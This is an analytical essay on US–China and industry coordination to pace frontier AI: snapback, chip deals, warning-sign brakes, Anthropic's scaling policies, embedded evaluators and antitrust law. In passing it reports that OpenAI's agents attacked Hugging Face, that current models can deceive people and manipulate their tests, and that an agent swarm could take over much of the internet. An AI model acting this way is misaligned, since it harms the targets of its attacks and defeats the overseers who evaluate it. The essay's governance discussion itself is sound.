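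Snapback also protected only one side. By 2016 Iran had shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and taken about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of use. President Trump left the deal in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and the United States fully restored its sanctions within six months. Iran's only remedy was to stop complying, which it began to do in 2019. Chinese negotiators know this history and would probably want some restriction of their own that returned automatically if Washington broke its word.

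### The trade truce of 2025

The United States and China came close to such an arrangement in trade. In autumn 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, chips and weapons. The United States had just extended its export blacklist to any company at least half-owned by a listed one. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, each side suspended its new rule until 10 November 2026. Under the American order, the blacklist rule would return after that date unless officials acted.

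The two suspensions were easy to reverse, and each government could see whether the other was complying. Each government also controlled something the other badly needed. Rhodium Group, a research firm, had already interpreted Washington's reversal on Nvidia's H20 chips as an admission that China's control of raw materials gave it leverage.

The truce did not settle the terms on which China could buy chips. According to CEPA, an American policy institute, the United States began considering licences for certain advanced chips case by case in January 2026 and put a 25 per cent tariff on some of them some weeks later. AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* quotes a Reuters report from May that Chinese companies were holding off on approved purchases after guidance from Beijing. Buyers had to show that they had adequate security and would not use the chips for military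 purposes.

The governments kept talking throughout the year. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that in September they agreed to continue their trade talks. It is unclear whether they renewed each suspension when the year ended on 10 November. Trump and Xi met again nine days later, the day the American licence rule for chips rented abroad took effect. The truce therefore did not stop Washington from adding a different kind of restriction.

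Short suspensions can also become less effective when they are repeatedly renewed. The two countries had earlier relied on 90-day pauses in their tariffs, and a contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* thought the policy was losing credibility as leverage. If a government threatens to restore a tariff every three months and postpones it every time, its rival will stop expecting the tariff. A longer term would also suit AI research better, since a company can hardly reorganise its research around a limit that may end in 90 days.

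### Four proposals for AI

The broadest current proposal is a draft treaty from MIRI, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the size of training runs and stop dangerous research until developers could proceed without risking catastrophe. People could keep using existing AI.

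Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries should agree in advance on warning signs, and on which work would slow or stop when one appeared, rather than try to agree on a permanent speed limit. Her proposed warning signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power.

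Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They therefore propose that the United States offer a mutual deal and be prepared to restrict China's chip supply if it refuses.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes coordination with authoritarian governments as the third step of its plan. It distinguishes four grades of agreement between states: a ban on narrow dangerous uses, shared testing, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and full pacing.

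The table separates Amodei's grades because they carry such different risks. Most of its entries are inferences about how each arrangement would work.

| Arrangement | What triggers restraint | Who could end it | What an abandoned party has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | Signature | Either government, though it would gain little | Almost nothing |
| Shared testing | A new model that is ready for tests | Either government | Secrets about its models and tests |
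| Speed limit on self-improvement | AI-run research that reaches a set pace | Either government | Months of faster research |
| Full pacing | Signature, or an agreed level of capability | Either government | Its lead, or its chance to catch up |
| Pacing in return for chips | A deal made under threat of throttling | Washington by cutting supply, Beijing by speeding up | For Washington, the chips delivered. For Beijing, the time it waited |
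| Warning signs with automatic brakes | An agreed sign | Whoever can dispute or block a finding | Progress during the pause |
| MIRI's halt | Entry into force | In practice, either the United States or China | Possibly years of research |

### Paying for restraint with chips

The student essay in China Focus sets out three conditions for economic pressure, taken from the political scientist William Norris. The country applying pressure must need the trade less than its target does. The target must have no other supplier at a similar price. And the demand must be small enough for the target to accept.

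A mutual deal meets the last condition better than the existing controls, which offer China no way to catch up. The first two conditions are less certain. China can retaliate, since by the essay's figure it produces about 70 per cent of the world's rare earths. It also turned down chips that Washington had approved. The terms attached may partly explain that refusal, but Beijing clearly values independence from American suppliers more than China's AI companies do, and it can make them go without the chips.

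China's access to chips is also easier to cut off if it rents them than if it owns them. Suppose it has 100 units of computing power and a deal allows it to buy 5 more a month. After a year it has 160. If it then breaks the agreement, the United States can stop further deliveries but cannot recover the 60 units already in Chinese data centres. If Chinese companies had rented those 60 units in a third country, the owners could switch them off the same day.

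Renting the chips would make snapback much stronger, but Beijing might refuse it for that reason. It would fear that Washington would cut off access over an unrelated dispute, after Chinese developers had slowed down and come to depend on the chips. The host country could reduce this fear by agreeing to disconnect the chips only after inspectors from both sides, or a panel both sides had chosen, found a breach.

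ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026) shows how Beijing responded to a proposal that combined chip controls with cooperation. After Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for both in September, China's foreign ministry supported cooperation on AI and objected to confrontation and scaremongering. Amodei wants to keep the controls whatever China does. If Washington followed his advice, it could not use the controls as a bargaining tool, because it could not offer to lift them.

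### Who stops when a warning sign appears

Automatic brakes would make it easier for leaders to stop, because none of them would have to make a concession at the time. Wagman also accepts that inspectors will never be certain. She wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

A pause triggered by warning signs is difficult to arrange because one country will reach each sign first. Suppose the sign is AI doing 90 per cent of AI research without human help, and American companies get there three months before Chinese ones. If everyone has to stop at once, China stays three months behind throughout the pause, and Salib and Goldstein expect it to reject that kind of deal. If only the Americans stop, China can catch up and then overtake them.

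A third rule would let each country advance only as far as the warning sign. China would catch up in about three months and then stop too. Washington would have to give up its lead and trust the inspectors to notice when Chinese companies reached the warning sign.

This may be closer to Amodei's position than it looks. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him as saying that any slowdown by American companies must be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian countries. With a lead of three months, they could work at half speed for six months before China, at full speed, caught up. A slowdown by the Americans alone would therefore be temporary. Under the third rule they would use up the same lead, but China would halt in return.

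Amodei proposes lengthening the American lead through chip controls and better security. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but points out that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its time to act is running out. A longer lead would give American companies more time to work on safety, but also give Beijing more reason to interfere.

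Somebody also has to decide whether a sign has appeared. A company close to the 90 per cent line could hold its figure at 89 or count its work differently, so inspectors would need access to its records well before it reached the line. Both governments would need a quick way to dispute a finding, perhaps within two weeks, during which the company would have to stop.

### Keeping the grades apart

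Narrow bans are the easiest for governments to keep. According to Shultz, Amodei told CBS News that the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism. Such a treaty could last indefinitely. Neither country wants terrorists to have these weapons, so neither would gain much by leaving or be much worse off if the other left.

Shared testing is harder to reverse, because withdrawing from an agreement cannot undo a disclosure. The parties would be safer exchanging results in small batches, starting with the tests that reveal least.

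In November Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A national law could have its own escalator clause, for example one that let American companies go faster if inspectors or intelligence agencies found that foreign developers had exceeded the limit. The Chinese government would then know that if its developers exceeded the limit, American companies could speed up too, and American legislators could answer the charge that they had restrained only their own country.

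If all four grades were in one treaty, a dispute over the most demanding one would put the others at risk. Russia's departure from START II shows how one withdrawal can lead to another. With separate agreements, the United States and China could drop full pacing and still keep the ban on bioweapons, their shared tests and the incident channel. But a government could also sign the easy agreements and never move on to the harder ones.

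### Ending a halt

MIRI's proposal is the hardest to combine with a right to leave, because its premise is that superintelligence built too early could kill everyone. A country that gave six months' notice and then built it would endanger other countries as much as one that cheated. But a government is unlikely to permanently give up its right to develop a technology it thinks may decide its future.

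Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in place until AI development can resume without the risks they describe. If Washington and Beijing both had to agree that this point had come, either could prolong the halt indefinitely, and the country with less to gain from new AI might do so. If either government could decide alone, the halt would last only until the more impatient one chose to end it. The coalition could ask a scientific panel to set tests in advance, but researchers do not yet agree on what would show that a superintelligence was safe.

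Amodei rejected a pause in November but has since moved a little towards the idea. In early December he said he would support a pause if it was global, verifiable and included China, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). But he doubted that such an agreement would last and preferred measures such as national regulation and chip export controls, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

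His doubt would matter less if the halt required less trust at the start. It could run for a year at a time and renew automatically unless one government gave six months' notice. Training limits and inspections would stay in force during the notice period, and both sides would keep their engineers and chips ready for use. The other government would have those six months to persuade the one leaving to stay, or to prepare for its exit.

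## Pledges by AI companies to slow down together

AI companies can slow down without waiting for their governments to negotiate a halt. Each controls its own chips and staff, and can promise publicly to stop at a certain point, or to stop if its rivals do. In judging such a pledge, it helps to know whether it depends on what other companies do, whether outsiders can tell if the company is keeping it, and what the company would lose by breaking it.

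A pledge to slow down only if rivals do too protects the company from exploitation, but it may never take effect, because each company can wait for the others to go first. An unconditional pledge takes effect at once but becomes hard to keep if a rival pulls ahead.

### Early promises

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and left the details to later agreements.

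If the two leading projects worked together, neither would have to rush the last and most dangerous stage. But OpenAI itself would decide whether the rival was close enough and careful enough, when its staff and investors had the most to lose by saying yes. Two equally advanced companies could both sign such a clause and each expect the other to yield. Outsiders could not check OpenAI's decision, and the company would face no penalty except embarrassment for ignoring the clause.

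Anthropic made a more definite promise in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original text, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The commitment didn't depend on a rival stopping first. Anthropic could loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

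In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exceptions in its policy, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

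The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for one company but dangerous when several follow it. Suppose a careless developer creates a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and each company that relaxes its safeguards in response adds one percentage point. If five companies did this, each could call its contribution small, but together they would raise the risk to 15 per cent.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

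Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. It separated what the company planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and Anthropic said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

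An appendix lists what Anthropic will still do in particular circumstances.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make a strong case for safety | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
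| A competitor has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise to delay would apply in the most worrying case, in which Anthropic is level with a careless competitor. The first requires Anthropic to have a clear lead, and the second requires every serious competitor to be safe. Anthropic would also judge both conditions itself, and it concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to do so. In April the company added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves it free to pause but does not oblige it to.

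Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it published the changes. But the old promise was valuable because it did not depend on rivals, and Anthropic withdrew it before any rival had tested it. The change also showed how little a company risks by dropping such a promise. Anthropic attracted bad publicity, but nine months later investors bought its shares in the largest stock offering on record.

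Anthropic said in June that it expected to join a verified pause. This is close to what a player in a trust dilemma should say, but the company cannot act on it until someone builds the means of verification.

### September 2026

Some delays came before company leaders called for a slowdown. In the early summer the US government made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026), and made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its next model, Astra, because of what hackers might do with it. OpenAI chose that delay itself, but by November a later version of Astra was one of the two best public models.

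Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about AI. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI's growing ability to help build its successors had made progress much faster since about the summer. The second was that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

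Amodei also explained why he now supported a slowdown, which he had thought made little sense in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious extent, so researchers would have learned little by studying them for longer. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to work on safety.

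The essay's plan has three steps, but Anthropic committed only to the first, which is to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The second step is to set common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries. This requires cooperation from other companies and probably help from governments. The third step requires agreements between states.

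Sam Altman, who had quickly endorsed pacing, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Musk sells Anthropic much of its data-centre capacity. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed support within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed, according to Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

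An executive can endorse the idea of slowing down without promising to do it. The firmest new commitment in September, which only two of these companies made, was to allow outside monitoring.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work in a company's offices with its badges and laptops. Under Amodei's plan, they check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November, and the essay from that month notes that a White House accord on AI had recommended similar steps across the industry. It is unclear whether OpenAI has let any in.

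Evaluators address the main weakness of earlier pledges, which was that outsiders could not see inside the company. A promise to wait before using a new model in research means little if nobody outside can see what the research teams are running.

The nonprofit evaluator METR has already shown what outsiders can learn this way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. In November they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

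The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, so it may apply less well to messier work.

A doubling matters because Anthropic's policy uses it as a threshold. The company counts a model as "highly capable" if it observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress, and AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing and better algorithms combined, twice the progress means two such years in one, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. After reviewing the company's August risk report, METR agreed that the danger of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section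 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of the progress it expected rather than what it had seen.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. A rival deciding whether to slow down would therefore have to trust METR without seeing the redacted evidence, and might also want evaluators of its own choosing.

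### What Anthropic held back in November

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay that announced several voluntary steps.

- Anthropic put off the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable.
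- It paused the general release of new frontier models, a step that Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, attributes to a wish to let safety measures catch up.
- It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of the teams that build its models.

Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay, and that the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's systems. If Anthropic is not satisfied with progress by January, it will extend the delay.

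A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if the leading American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei says they are. It would halve a three-month lead. But outsiders have to take the company's word that the training would otherwise have begun in November, and a developer could announce a "delay" to a run it was not ready to start. Moving senior researchers away from building models is harder to fake, because the researchers and their colleagues know what they were working on before.

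The 14-day wait attracted the sharpest criticism. Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen the period. Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, six 14-day waits would delay disaster by 84 days. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by roughly 12 to 18 months.

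Six 14-day waits may set research back by less than 84 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would double their speed, they would lose only seven days of progress per wait, or 42 days in total. Anthropic may also use the new model for safety and security research during the wait, so someone has to decide which projects count as safety. Checking this would take evaluators with access to the research teams, because it can't be verified from a blog post.

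Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Others reply that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one will just take its place, the same argument Anthropic gave in February. The 14-day wait is a compromise between these positions, and the gap between 14 and 90 days roughly indicates how much more Anthropic would do if others had to do it too.

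A short trial has some value as the kind of first step Osgood recommended. But Anthropic describes its steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so it could end the wait without breaking a promise.

The table applies the three questions to the main pledges. The entries are judgements.

| Pledge | Does it depend on others? | Can outsiders observe it? | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
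| OpenAI's 2018 charter clause | Yes, on a careful rival close to success | No, OpenAI judges the rival | Embarrassment |
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | No, except in an emergency | Partly, through its published reports | Bad publicity, as in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's 2026 promises to delay | Yes, on its lead or its rivals' precautions | Hardly | Small, since Anthropic decides when they apply |
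| Anthropic's June statement on a joint pause | Yes, on a verified pause by others | Not until verification exists | Small, since it is an expectation |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Yes, though the company can redact findings | High once they are inside, because they could say that they had lost access |
| 14-day wait | No | Only by evaluators | Small, since it is an experiment |
| Training delay | No | Only by evaluators and staff | Small, though staff would know |
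| Pause in releases | No | Yes, by anyone | Some embarrassment, offset by new sales |

A pause in releases is the easiest pledge for outsiders to monitor, but it slows AI research less than limits on internal use do.

### Antitrust law

A joint promise would give each company more assurance than separate ones, but it might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

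Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead grants that a court might see AI differently, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general even if federal officials chose not to sue.

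The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they had dealt with the danger. The table lists the four versions of this scheme and Felstead's assessment of each.

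| Version | Why companies pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because each company decides alone |
| Agreement | They have promised each other | High |
| Shared auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Law | The government requires it | Little or none |

Advance notice, inspections and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement. If negotiators left these measures out to reduce the legal risk, each company would have less reason to trust that its rivals would keep to the pause.

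Altman is right that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to take steps it can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, but an agreement with Anthropic to train more slowly might still need one. Amodei accepts in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have asked for comments on guidance for collaboration between competitors, and could use it to say which safety agreements they would weigh on their merits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny can also deter milder cooperation, such as joint testing and sharing safety information. Guidance would help most with these milder forms, since private plaintiffs could still sue over a full pause.

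### Investors, customers and staff

Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock offering, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its share price rose about 8 per cent, to $98.85, in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, although its new shareholders could have responded by selling. The price had fallen below the $83 offering price the week before.

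One good day of trading does not show that investors like restraint. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports weekend rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, which might have attracted some buyers. Investors may also have expected a six-week delay to have little effect on sales. Share prices had slipped in September, when the whole industry seemed about to slow down. A six-month delay while OpenAI kept releasing models would be a better test. OpenAI avoided some of this investor pressure by deciding not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

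Losing customers is a more immediate problem for a company that stops releasing models. Customers can keep using its existing models, but those who want the strongest one may switch to a rival, and a business that has rebuilt its software around the rival's model may not come back. Companies could lose fewer customers by pausing together, but antitrust lawyers are suspicious of agreements that protect companies from competition in this way.

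Employees can make a company more or less likely to keep a safety pledge. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in that practice. A company that broke a popular safety pledge might lose employees to its competitors. However, Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have recently broken with Anthropic, some because they think it has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. If the most cautious employees leave, fewer people remain to object when the company reconsiders a pledge.

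Each additional company makes a joint pledge more likely to fail. If five companies each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping their word, the chance that all five do is about 59 per cent. Amodei similarly writes in the November essay that "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public.

### Who would benefit

Some critics think leading companies want limits to protect their position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's plan would "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. A company that already has an excellent model loses less from a slowdown than one trying to build its first.

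Palihapitiya's objection is weaker against Amodei's proposed law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A waiting period for each new frontier model would fall first on whoever was ahead, and smaller companies could keep improving until they came close to the leaders. The objection is stronger against other parts of the plan, such as Amodei's call for the government to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. A crackdown might keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict of interest by letting an independent agency set the thresholds, with no company holding a veto.

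Another objection is that companies should not police themselves. Amodei agrees, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation" by large technology companies as a complete solution. He compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and negotiated what they could publish. Voluntary access is still worth having while Congress debates, because it helps officials learn what evaluators need to see.

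### Turning the pledges into law

The five principles in Amodei's November essay would make most of these pledges compulsory. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block releases, internal use or training.
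- Evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
- A waiting period would limit how quickly companies could use a new model to build the next.
- The law would also restrain the industry's overall pace, by blocking models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

With a law, a company would no longer have to rely on its American rivals' promises, evaluators would have a right to be on site, and breaking the rules could bring penalties larger than the profit from an early launch. A law would also remove most of the antitrust problem. It would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei pairs it with tighter controls on chips and on remote access to data centres.

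Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected President Trump to veto any regulation they passed, and doubted that enough Republicans would help override him. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction. The states could act sooner. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm their carelessness causes, even if they have followed every rule.
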